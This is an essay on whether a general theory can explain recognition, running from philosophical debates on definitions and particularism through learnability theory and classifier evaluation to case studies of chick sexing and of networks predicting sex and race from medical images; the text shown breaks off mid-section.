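# Whether a general theory can capture how instances of concepts are recognised

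## What a general theory of recognition would have to do

Recognition is the judgement, usually made from perception, that something is an instance of a kind (a face, a game, a letter A) or a particular individual met before. People make such judgements all day, quickly and mostly correctly, but can seldom say how. Philosophers since Plato have disagreed about whether this ability rests on something general that a theory could describe. Psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers have since built theories and machines that bear on the question.

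People can recognise a table at once even if they have never seen that one before, and even if it has three legs and folds against the wall. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave tables as an example of something people have learned to recognise by a procedure they find hard to articulate. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made much the same point about faces. Must tables have something in common that people are responding to, and if so, could anyone write it down?

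In 1966 the philosopher P. T. Geach accused Plato's Socrates of a fallacy. Wolfsdorf's *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* sets out Geach's reading, on which Socrates held that nobody knows she is applying a term correctly unless she can give a general criterion for it, and that examples are no use in looking for the criterion. Geach objected that people plainly know a great deal that they cannot define. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* replies that, for Plato, any claim to knowledge invites a request for an explanation, and that it follows only that one cannot *know* an example to be genuine before one has the general account. Even if this defence works, it concerns knowledge in a demanding sense. A theory of recognition has to explain the visitor's ability to tell tables from other things, whether or not Plato would credit her with knowledge.

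The modern form of the dispute comes from ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines generalism as the view that rational moral judgement depends on a suitable supply of moral principles. Particularism is the view that good judgement of cases does not depend on principles, and that no set of principles could replace it. Both positions extend easily from judging acts cruel to recognising tables. So does one argument for generalism in the same entry: if a good judge's ability is not magic, it must rest on at least an implicit knowledge of regularities that connect the features she can detect with the verdicts she reaches. For tables, that argument supports the existence of some regularity between what reaches the eye and what the viewer concludes. It leaves open whether the regularity is short, whether anyone could state it, and whether it has much to do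 with what makes a thing a table.

### Four ways to capture an act of recognition

For most of the history of philosophy, a single theory seemed able to explain all of this. Margolis and Laurence (2003), in *Concepts*, call it the Classical Theory. It holds that a concept consists of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for falling under it. BACHELOR, for instance, consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, and applies to everything that meets both conditions. A person recognises a bachelor by checking the two conditions, and learns the concept by putting them together. If the theory were true, this one definition would be enough to settle what bachelors are, predict how people sort them, and explain how children learn the concept.

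The theory has few adherents left. The first objection Margolis and Laurence give is that two thousand years of searching have produced few definitions. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, but this definition has counterexamples. Suppose a man watches what he takes to be this year's Wimbledon final, sees McEnroe beat Connors, and concludes that McEnroe is the champion. The broadcast is a recording of last year's match, but McEnroe did in fact win again this year. The man's belief is true and justified, but few people would call it knowledge. Everyday words are also hard to define. Wittgenstein failed to find a definition of "game", and defining "bachelor" as "unmarried man" would count the Pope as a bachelor.

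Without a definition to do all the work, "capturing" recognition can mean four different things:

- A definition states what all and only the instances share, in terms that someone can apply without already being able to recognise them.
- A predictive model sorts new instances as the recogniser does, whether or not anyone can follow how.
- A surveyable account is short enough for a person to grasp as a whole and apply.
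- A theory of learning explains in general how people, animals or machines acquire such abilities, as opposed to what each ability contains.

An invented example shows that people can recognise instances of a concept without being able to say how. A factory presses buttons in an old mould and a new one, the buttons get mixed, and a worker called Ana sorts them by eye. She gets 90% right but cannot explain how she does it.

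An old button is one that came out of the old mould. Anyone with the press log can apply this definition without error. But Ana has never seen the log, so the definition doesn't explain how she recognises old buttons, and it doesn't help predict which ten buttons she will get wrong.

Next, an engineer photographs ten thousand buttons, records Ana's answer to each, and trains a network until its answers match hers on 97 of every 100 new buttons, including most of those she gets wrong. The network is a predictive model made up of several million numbers that nobody can interpret. Because it repeats her mistakes, it cannot be a definition of an old button either.

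The foreman has a rule on a card: if the rim is dull, call it old. This is surveyable, and it agrees with Ana on 80 buttons in 100. Some old buttons have shiny rims, so the rule defines nothing, and it predicts her answers much less well than the network does. (Had it agreed with her every time, it would have been a predictive model too. Nothing rules that out in advance.)

Finally, the training officer has found that newcomers reach Ana's level after guessing at about 2,000 buttons and hearing the right answer each time, and that the same method works for coins and seeds. She can predict how the next trainee will do without knowing anything about rims or moulds.

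Real concepts show the same gaps. A grandmother is the mother of somebody's parent, but someone guessing by eye relies on grey hair, wrinkles and glasses. Margolis and Laurence point out that these features fit the film character Mrs Doubtfire, who is not a grandmother, but not Tina Turner, who is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* adds that the conditions for being an instance may differ from what a person believes they are, and that both may differ from what she uses when she sorts. Ana, for example, might sincerely but wrongly report that she sorts by weight.

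Machine learning researchers have had to decide how short is "short enough to grasp" for their own models. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed a strict test: a person should be able to contemplate the entire model at once and step through every calculation from input to answer in reasonable time. He admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought that human limits confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. The test depends on a model's size, not its type, so an enormous list of plain if-then rules can fail where a small network passes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this test, and limits the depth of its decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions) to meet it.

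Theories of learning also vary in strength. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines, though nobody can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Lipton (2016) thought training itself was less well understood, since nobody could guarantee beforehand that the training methods for deep networks would work on a new problem. The two positions are compatible because someone can understand the code that trains a network without knowing why the training works.

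Valiant's theory offers a guarantee but covers much less. His learner receives random positive examples of a concept and may also submit test cases to an "oracle" that answers yes or no. For a number *h* that the user picks, the learner must produce, with probability at least 1 − 1/*h*, a program that never accepts a non-instance and misses at most a fraction 1/*h* of the instances, weighted by how often they turn up. With *h* = 100, that means at least a 99 per cent chance of missing no more than 1 per cent. To keep learning feasible, the number of steps may grow only polynomially with *h* and the size of the problem. Valiant proved that three families of logical formulas are learnable in this sense. He also argued that if secure codes exist, some functions that are easy to compute are not learnable from examples, so a concept could have a compact rule that no learner could recover from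 its instances.

### No rule, or no rule that anyone can state

When Ana shrugs, at least three explanations fit. She may be following a rule she cannot put into words, there may be a rule too long for anybody to put into words, or there may be no rule.

Defenders of the Classical Theory have relied on the explanation that definitions exist but may be tacit, out of reach of introspection. Margolis and Laurence report a general feeling that definitions are hard to find because there aren't any. This is a judgement of likelihood after a long search, not a proof, though experiments add some weight to it. If people understood "convince" through a tacit definition such as "cause to believe", the word should take more mental processing than "believe", and no experiment has shown that it does. Margolis and Laurence allow that the experiments may have been too crude.

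A general theory might also be too long to understand. Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules in order of priority make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for Go. Any short list leaves out many rules that would still improve play, which is why nobody has managed to condense the game in centuries of writing instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that recognising objects is more like Go, because the visible world is full of peculiarities that cannot be summarised, and they hold that understanding needs a compact description. They offered this as a conjecture in 2019 and acknowledged that someone might yet find a language in which trained networks are easy to describe.

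The strongest claim by far is that there is no rule at all. Philosophers often express this by calling concepts shapeless, meaning that the instances of a concept share nothing that can be stated in terms independent of the concept. Particularists have argued for something similar about cruelty and kindness. Failing to state a rule, however many times, does not establish the claim, because people would also fail if the rule were hidden or very long.

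Trained networks complicate the claim further. *Understanding understanding* (2020) describes such a network as a function *y* = *N*(*x*, *W*), where *x* is the input, *y* the answer and *W* the full set of adjustable numbers, all of which an engineer can look up. In a thin sense, the network is a written rule, stated in terms of brightness values rather than tables or buttons. Where a network sorts things as people do, it is hard to maintain that nothing connects the independent description with the verdict. A particularist has two replies left: that the match may fail on cases unlike those already tried, and that several million numbers are not what anyone meant by a principle.

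### Kinds and individuals

Abid (2022), in *Recognition and the perception–cognition divide*, distinguishes type-recognition, such as seeing that something is a face, from token-recognition, such as seeing that it is a friend's face. In type-recognition, a person uses a thing's appearance to place it in a category, typically one at the everyday level of "dog" or "car". The person need not have encountered that particular thing before. Abid, for example, easily sees that his cousin's newly adopted dog is a dog when it greets him for the first time. In token-recognition, a person registers that she has observed this very thing before. The earlier observation can be indirect, so someone who has seen the actor Hugh Grant only in films can recognise him in the street.

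Abid tentatively concludes that recognising an individual and recognising a kind can each occur without the other. Abid's counterexample to the view that recognising an individual is recognising its kind and then adding detail is an animal running through trees at dusk. The observer makes out only a medium-sized creature with brownish fur and does not realise that it is a dog, but he is sure it is the creature he saw there the day before.

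Abid also distinguishes token-recognition from keeping track of something over a few seconds, as when a cyclist passes behind a truck. Such tracking fails if the gap in time or space is too large, but people can recognise things after long gaps. In one experiment he cites, people did better than chance at picking out pictures they had last seen eight to fourteen years earlier. Recognition also doesn't require remembering where or when one encountered something before, since a face can be familiar even if one never places it.

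For a theory, the difference between kinds and individuals matters most for what a definition could look like. The instances of a kind may share some visible feature. A woman on the platform is *this friend* because she is the same person as before, and an identical twin could share her every visible feature without being her. A definition of the individual therefore doesn't help explain how anyone recognises her. People with Capgras syndrome show how specific the ability to recognise an individual is. Abid (2023), in *Recognition is an Interface Between Perception and Cognition*, describes the patient as knowing that he has a partner and seeing that the person beside him resembles her perfectly, but not registering that it is her.

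Abid then argues that recognition is irreducible, meaning that no set of more basic mental capacities fully accounts for it. In particular, he rejects the idea that a person recognises a friend by matching a present impression against a past one. This does not rule out a general theory, because his claim concerns only capacities that belong to the whole person. He accepts models in which systems within the person compare stored and incoming information, and a predictive model could be built from such comparisons. He presents irreducibility as an empirical hypothesis that evidence can support but not strictly verify.

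### What a trained classifier is

Machines now sort many things by kind and by individual. Abid leaves open whether a face-recognition device literally recognises anyone or does so only in the sense that a thermostat "knows" the temperature. Either way, one can ask how well its sorting matches a person's.

A classifier is a system that assigns an input to one of several categories. The kind that matters most here is the neural network, and training one begins with examples that carry labels, such as photographs of buttons marked "old" or "new". The photograph enters as a long list of numbers, which record the brightness of each dot. A first layer of simple units works on this list. In a common design each unit multiplies every incoming number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

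output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A second layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on through perhaps dozens of layers, until the last gives a score for each category.

The weights start out random, so the first scores are no better than guesses. The training program measures the error, which is how far the scores are from the labels. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many examples. Programmers don't choose the final weights or write any code that mentions a rim.

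Shortly before the final scores, the network has turned the photograph into a shorter list of numbers, often a few hundred, called an embedding. The embedding can be treated as a point in a space where distance stands for dissimilarity. Embeddings make it possible to recognise individuals who were not among the training examples. If a network has learned to put photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart, a program can measure the distance between the points for two photographs of a stranger and answer "same person" if it is below a set limit.

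A network with enough weights could memorise its training examples, so engineers test it on new ones. Lipton explains that they usually split one collection at random into training and test items and compare performance on the two. This guards against memorisation, but not against misleading regularities that run through the whole collection. He cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the records, because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so it would have been dangerous to use the model to decide who needed treatment.

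The simplest test result is accuracy, the share of test items that the classifier gets right. Accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. If one button in a hundred is old, a program that always answers "new" scores 99 per cent. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. The curve shows how the share of positives caught rises with the share of negatives wrongly flagged as one lowers the score needed for a "yes". Google's *Classification*, a page of its machine-learning course, explains that the area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

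Suppose three old buttons score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two new ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The old button scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an old button and a new one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Accuracy depends on the threshold. If every button scoring above 0.6 is called old, four of the five are classified correctly, and with a threshold of 0.8, three are.

Textbooks differ on how far to trust AUROC when positives are rare. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that the curve can be misleading in such cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, because it measures how well the scores separate two groups and was never meant to reflect the consequences of mistakes. The second position is right about what AUROC measures, but the warning matters in practice. Suppose 100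 people in a population of 100,000 have a disease, and a test catches 90 per cent of positives and wrongly flags 10 per cent of negatives. The test will find 90 of the people with the disease and produce 9,990 false alarms.

Both measures compare a classifier's answers with labels, so it matters where the labels came from. The engineer's network used Ana's own answers as labels, so its score measured how well it predicted her. If the same network were trained on labels from the press log instead, it might get 99 buttons in 100 right and beat her. But it would agree with her only about 90 times in 100, which would make it a worse model of her than the version that learned her mistakes.

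## Telling male from female chicks on the day they hatch

Ana is invented, but hatcheries have employed people like her since the 1930s. Egg producers want hens, because cockerels lay no eggs, eat feed and keep the hens from food and water. But cockerels don't grow a comb for about a month, and almost nobody can tell them from females on the day they hatch. A chick sexer squeezes out the chick's droppings, turns its vent (the opening below the tail, or cloaca) partly inside out, and looks under a bright lamp at a pinhead-sized bump that sexers call the bead. Half a second later, the sexer puts the chick in the tray for males or the tray for females.

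Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals who had each sexed chicks full time for 18 to 36 years. On average, they gave their top speed as 960 birds an hour and their best accuracy as 99.4 per cent. These figures are self-reported, but hatcheries kept careful records because they paid by results. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for every correct bird and charged 35 cents for every mistake. The five sexers said they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy, and two to six years, at roughly a million birds a year, to reach their peak.

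People kept chickens for thousands of years without learning to sex chicks on the day they hatch. Japanese researchers worked out a method in the 1920s. According to Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing*, a Japanese school offering two-year courses had trained more than 1,400 sexers by 1934. That year a Japanese delegation demonstrated the method in Vancouver to hatchery representatives from Washington State, and schools opened in Washington and California.

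### Knowing without reasons

Philosophers became interested in chick sexers because of a dispute about knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a true belief can count as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. Their opponents think that knowing something requires some grasp of one's grounds for believing it. A sexer who is nearly always right but can't say how she does it seems to support the reliabilists. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey quotes the sexer R. D. Martin, whose colleague had told him about one chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

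Robert Brandom, who used the example in a 1998 paper on reliabilism, accepted that people who otherwise give and ask for reasons can sometimes know things in this way. But he argued that not all knowledge could work like that, because creatures who could never judge themselves or anyone else to be reliable would be more like thermometers than like users of concepts.

The example spread well beyond this debate and was retold less accurately. A psychology textbook caption, Macmillan's *Hmm … male or female?*, describes experienced sexers as people who just know at a glance. In one philosophical version, the sexer learned the skill by growing up around chickens and wrongly thinks she is going by what she sees and touches. Real sexers do go by what they see, and nobody had learned the skill by growing up around chickens.

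Reliabilism requires only that the sexer cannot state her method, even if someone else could. It is a further inference that if people with decades of practice can't give the rule, there isn't one. Chick sexing is a good case for testing that inference because somebody looked for the rule.

### A minute of instruction

A well-known textbook on perceptual learning reproduced 18 pictures of chick vents, nine male and nine female, which T. H. Canfield had published in 1941. Biederman had looked at them on and off for almost two decades without seeing what separated the sexes, and nearly all the other psychologists he asked admitted that they couldn't see it either. Then in 1984 a newspaper profiled Heimer Carlson of Petaluma, California, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years.

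Biederman and Shiffrar watched Carlson sort several hundred birds and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they found a simple difference: the male bead is convex, and the female bead is flat or concave. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was how to tell the sexes apart. Some of the other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

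The difference between the sexes suits human vision. A bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas apparent length and curvature change as the viewer moves. Biederman and Shiffrar hold that people use contrasts that stay stable across viewpoints whenever they can, and are slow and inaccurate with those that don't.

An experiment tested how much of the skill this one contrast could account for by having 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks sort the 18 pictures by intuition. Half then spent about a minute reading an instruction sheet, which explained how to find the bead, between or just above the ends of two large lobes. The sheet described male beads as round and full like a ball or watermelon and female ones as flattish or pointed like an upside-down pine tree, with two small drawings of each. This half then sorted the pictures again in a new order. The other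 half sorted them again without instruction, and nobody received feedback on the first attempt. The five professionals sorted the same pictures.

| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The uninstructed group's accuracy fell from 59.0 to 54.1 per cent, so practice with the pictures doesn't explain the instructed group's improvement. (Biederman and Shiffrar split the 36 novices in half but give this result for 16 people, and do not explain the difference.) Biederman and Shiffrar didn't assign the novices to groups at random. The instructed novices were all in Santa Cruz and the uninstructed ones all in Buffalo. This probably matters little, since the two groups started with almost the same accuracy.

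Novices with a minute's reading beat people with decades of experience partly because Canfield had made the pictures to show rare and difficult types, which lowered the professionals' score. None of the five professionals ever got the most common types wrong. The second column of the table weights each picture by how often Canfield had found its type among 10,000 chicks, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The professionals had also never worked from pictures, and most of them said they had reservations about doing so.

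Which pictures people got wrong is more informative than their scores. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated the share of each group that judged each of the 18 pictures correctly, then correlated these shares between groups. A correlation near 1 means that two groups found the same pictures hard, and one near 0 means that there was no connection. The correlation between novices and professionals was .21 before instruction and .82 afterwards, so the share of the variation in the professionals' results that the novices' results accounted for rose from 4 to 67 per cent. After instruction, the novices' results correlated more strongly with the professionals' than with their own from a minute earlier (.63).

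One picture shows how this could come about. All five professionals called one female chick a male. Her bead was concave but looked convex from the camera's angle. Anyone judging by convexity would make that mistake, so it is some evidence that the professionals were judging by convexity. It isn't proof, because someone who matched whole vents against remembered ones might have made the same mistake. The experiment also can't separate the effect of learning what to look for from that of learning where to look. Before instruction, most novices had guessed that a prominent bead meant a male, which is right more often than chance.

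Even so, the experts' inability to state a rule does not show that none exists here. None of the sexers could remember seeing a diagram like those on the sheet during training. They had learned by sexing live birds, which an expert then checked. Yet a one-page rule taught people new to the task most of what they needed to sort the pictures, and led them to make many of the same errors as the professionals.

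Oregon State University's *Sexing Chicks* describes an earlier attempt to write the method down. An early Japanese trainee called Kojima had learned to look for a bump on the males, but then found doubtful bumps on many of his females. After examining 20,000 chicks, he wrote a guide to the bumps' different forms and colours. The trade therefore had written explanations from its early days, although philosophers described its sexers as unable to explain themselves.

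### What the rule leaves over

In the terms of the previous section, the convexity rule is a surveyable account, and on Canfield's pictures it predicts the professionals' judgements fairly well. But it does not define "male". When sexers disagreed about a bird, they settled the matter by cutting it open and examining its sex organs. The chick sexer is therefore a limited test for anyone who thinks that concepts such as "game" or "cruel" have no definition, because "male" has one, and an observer can check it without any skill at reading beads. Only the way sexers recognised a male from the outside seemed impossible to state.

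The rule also falls well short of professional work. The instructed novices sorted about 90 in 100 pictures correctly, after weighting. Someone who sorted live birds that accurately would owe that 1960s hatchery $2.60 for every hundred. The novices did not sort live birds, and Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that they would have matched the professionals, since the work also takes dexterous and sensitive hands.

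Part of the shortfall comes from the pictures. Professionals scored only 84.1 per cent on them after weighting, compared with 99 per cent at work. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that photographs hide the contour. With a live chick, a sexer can vary the pressure slightly, making the bead swell and shrink so that its shape shows. If they are right, the rule may work much better on live birds than on photographs, but they did not test this.

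The rest of the shortfall involves what sexers call "types". Sexers said they looked for the bead but also matched types, and that learning the types was what took years. One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that sexers need types for the unusual birds whose beads show no clear contour either way. For such a bird, the sexer may rely on some other detail that is informative only for that type. Sexers can't ignore these birds if a hatchery demands 99 per cent accuracy, but they may handle thousands of ordinary chicks before seeing another.

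If this is right, the skill consists of a short rule for most birds and many remembered cases for the rest. Models that compare new items with remembered ones have predicted well how people sort rocks, but nobody has fitted one to chick sexers. Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of rare types, with the critical features marked, would speed up training. In a sense, such an album would set out the rest of the method, but with a thousand types for each sex it would be too long for anyone to grasp as a whole.

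### Why experts cannot say

Horsey sees nothing special in chick sexers' inability to say how they tell males from females. He thinks they have acquired the same sort of ability with vents that everyone has with chairs and tigers, and that people who have this sort of ability don't know how they do it.

Horsey sees two ways to explain the feeling of knowing at a glance. The sexer may respond to the whole, with no smaller features involved, or she may respond to particular features without being aware of it. He favours features, mainly because of evidence from reading. Fluent readers feel they take in whole words at once, but in experiments by Van Orden and colleagues, people asked whether a word named a flower often accepted "rows", evidently because they had turned the letters into sounds without noticing. Birdwatchers likewise speak of a bird's "jizz", an overall look they can recognise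 but not break down. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a distant wader with a jizz none of them knew, which turned out to be a very common bird that had lost its tail.

The argument from reading is an analogy. Letters are separate items that an experimenter can swap one at a time, and nobody has done the same with the parts of a chick's vent. The analogy shows that a feeling of seeing the whole is compatible with a process that uses parts, so the feeling can't rule out parts to describe, but the description might still be long. Horsey borrows a model in which people check cues in a fixed order, the same for every object of a given sort, and stop once only one answer remains. That model fits the bead rule better than the types, where the cue that matters depends on the bird.

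Horsey also suggests why thousands of years of poultry keeping produced no sexers. People can pick up regularities without knowing it, but experiments suggest they do so only in things they are attending to. They attend to faces and animals unprompted, but not to a pinhead-sized bump inside a chick. Training directs their attention to the bump, and unconscious learning can then begin. This is the start of a theory of learning, and it fits the novices' results, since a good part of what they lacked was knowing where to look.

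### Machines that read the vent

According to the 2026 review *Excess Cockerels in the Context of Legal Regulations, Animal Welfare*, vent sexing by hand is still the main method in commercial layer hatcheries, and anatomical description still guides the training. Several groups have tried to automate the judgement.

*Using machine vision to realize semi-automatic sex recognition of chicks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from two-second phone videos of vents. The chicks were hybrids whose feather colour gives away their sex, so the labels did not depend on a sexer's opinion, but the classifier depended heavily on what sexers know. Technicians marked the bead and its reflections on the training images, following their own rule that a male's bead looks dark when the folds around it look bright, and bright when they look dark. The network searches each frame for this pattern,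 and a program classifies the chick as male if enough frames contain it. On 600 test videos it was right 90.8 per cent of the time, and a larger version reached 92.2 per cent. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because Li and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on those same videos.

Saetiew, Nongkhunsan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated chick gender determination using optical coherence tomography and deep learning*, used near-infrared light to image cross-sections of the vent, and their network reached 79 per cent accuracy. They had only 30 chicks, with 40 images of each, and did not test the network on birds from elsewhere. They also found that people could sex the chicks by eye from the scans, because males show three cones and females two, and this rule gave near-perfect results in preliminary tests. Counting cones seems to have worked better here than the trained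 network, though the comparison is rough because the network also had to handle scans of chicks with unopened vents.

Whether such machines match people depends on which people they are compared with. Saetiew and colleagues put the accuracy of vent sexing at about 80 per cent, Li and colleagues credit skilled technicians with about 95 per cent, and Biederman and Shiffrar's veterans claimed over 99 per cent. The highest figures for a machine come from its manufacturer. WATTAgNet's *Chick vent sexing machine uses AI to reduce labor* reported from a 2023 trade meeting that a manager at Shanghai Xiashu Intelligent Company claimed 99 per cent accuracy at 1,000 to 1,200 chicks an hour. A later company profile in Poultry World gives 98.5 per cent. Neither report mentions an independent test. A person still has to pick up each chick and turn its vent towards the camera.

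All of these systems examine the vent, as Japanese sexers learned to do a century ago. *Facial Chick Sexing* (2024) describes one that uses the face instead. Its developers photographed 353 day-old chicks, whose faces show no sex difference that people notice, and trained a network that got the sex right about 82 per cent of the time. A professional sexer would do far better by examining the vent. But no expert had told the developers which part of the face to mark, and the same is true of the networks that tell men from women using a photograph of the retina.

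## Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A photograph of it shows the optic disc, a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, with blood vessels fanning out from it. To one side is the macula, which serves central vision and has a small pit, the fovea, at its centre. Doctors have examined the retina since the mid-nineteenth century, and ophthalmologists can read signs of many diseases in a photograph of it, but they couldn't tell whether the photograph came from a man or a woman. Unlike chick sexing, which people could do but not explain, this was something nobody could do until a neural network turned out to be able to. Researchers then tried to work out how the network did it.

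*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained on about 1.8 million photographs to predict several risk factors for heart disease, including sex. They predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5. The test patients were new, but they came from the same two sources as the training photographs, a British health study called UK Biobank and an American eye-screening service.

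A group of clinicians later got a similar result without writing any code. They gave 84,743 UK Biobank photographs to an automated training service, and the resulting network classified 86.5 per cent of its test photographs correctly, with an AUROC of 0.93. On 252 photographs from another clinic, accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent. Most of that drop came from diseased eyes. The network was right 85.4 per cent of the time when the fovea was healthy and 69.4 per cent when it was not.

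### Measuring features that doctors can name

A Japanese group measured features that eye doctors already had names for, rather than letting a network find its own cues. These included how oval the optic disc is, the angles at which the main vessels leave it, and the colour of the retina around it. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) review and extend this work in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*.

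They combined the measurements by logistic regression, which weights and adds them up as a single unit of a network does, but turns the total into a probability *p*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ))

A person can read this, unlike a network with millions of weights. In the first study, on 76 men and 36 women with an average age of 26, the method kept seven measurements and scored 77.9 per cent. The group has often called this figure an accuracy, but *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports it as an AUROC of 0.779. Women tended to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea, and a greener retina around the disc. The score was 0.804 with 42 measurements from each of 1,653 eyes, all from people over 40 on the island of Kumejima.

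That is well below 0.97, and Yamashita and colleagues think the gap suggests that their measurements may miss some of the differences between the sexes. They are probably right, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the studies used different people, cameras and amounts of data. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) had 135,667 photographs from a mixed clinical population, more than the clinicians had used for training, yet its network reached only 0.80. So a network may do no better than the regression if the photographs are less uniform. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same eyes.

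### Turning a network's cues into a lesson

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, tried to identify the cues used by their own network, which was 82.9 per cent accurate. They slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc made a large difference to the score in 80 per cent of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half.

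This showed where the cues were but not what they were. The group drew boxes around the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the boxes' sizes and positions overlapped too much between men and women to tell the sexes apart. After examining hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, the group settled on the angle between two veins that leave the disc on the side nearest the nose. This angle tends to be narrower in women.

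They then put a quiz online. Participants read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and judged 50 more without it. The 210 people who finished averaged 54 per cent, and the best scored around 70. Ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else.

Ipek Oruç's group in Vancouver was more systematic. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used pictures of a network's workings only to get ideas, which they then tested on photographs not used in training.

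They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes and made heat maps of the areas that contributed most to its answers. The maps highlighted the disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea. They also used a program to alter photographs gradually in whatever way raised the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their discs became sharper. In the "female" versions the disc faded.

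From these pictures the group drew 14 hypotheses. Men might have a larger, brighter or sharper-edged disc, for example, or a darker ring around it, or vessels that cover more of the retina and branch more often. The group measured each feature in 100 new photographs, and nine of the 14 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. (The paper's text and its tables disagree about one of the nine.) They then measured nine features again in another 400 photographs, with a correction for testing several things at once, and five held up. In men:

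- the vessels had a greater total length;
- they had more branching points;
- they had more branches;
- they covered more of the upper quarter of the retina on the temple side;
- the ring around the optic disc was darker.

The first three cues all describe how extensive the vessels are, so the five overlap. They are also weak. In the first 100 photographs, men's vessels averaged 379 branches and women's 329. In the next 400, the averages were 351 and 335, while individuals typically differed from the average for their sex by about 60. If the counts follow a bell curve, a random man has more branches than a random woman only about 58% of the time.

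Even so, the features could be taught. The group showed 26 ophthalmologists and 31 laypeople pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists got 51.6 per cent right and the laypeople 52.0, neither reliably better than guessing. Everyone then trained for about 15 minutes, with an illustrated presentation of the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards the ophthalmologists scored 65.9 per cent and the laypeople 66.2.

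AUROC measures how often the man's photograph is picked out of a random pair, so these percentages can be compared directly with the networks' scores.

| Who or what judged | Photographs used for learning | AUROC, or share of pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of Poplin and colleagues | 1.78 million | 0.97 |
| The clinicians' network | 84,743 | 0.93 |
| Regression on the Kumejima eyes | 1,653 | 0.80 |
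| Regression on the young adults | 112 | 0.78 |
| Network of Delavari and colleagues | 3,306 | 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets |
| People after the 15-minute training | 100, plus the presentation | 0.66 |

The people scored about as well as the network that their lesson came from. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with the lesson having passed on everything the network had learned. But two judges can both be right two-thirds of the time and still disagree about many eyes, so similar scores don't show that the people and the network judged the same eyes alike. In the chick experiment, novices who had been taught came to find the same pictures hard as the professionals did. Dieck and colleagues looked for something similar in their quiz and found no significant correlation between how confidently people and the network classified the same photographs.

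The training study also lacked a group that practised with feedback but was never told about the features, so it can't separate the effect of being told about them from the effect of practice. The researchers tested whether men's and women's retinas differ in the ways the pictures suggested, which doesn't establish whether the network was using those differences.

In an account published by the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, Oruç took the gap between 66 and 100 per cent to mean that more differences remain to be discovered. She seems to be right, because the networks trained on far more photographs use information in the retina that neither her group's lesson nor the Japanese measurements capture.

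### A patient's race in an X-ray

Researchers have tried harder to explain a similar finding about race, with less success. Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The AUROC for Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training images, depending on the network and the collection, and 0.96 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from other hospitals.

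Gichoya's group had no anatomical definition of race to check against, as they would have had for sex. They treated race as a social category and took patients' own reports as the correct answer. Their networks still detected some regularity that connects the chest X-rays with those reports.

The group tested one candidate explanation after another:

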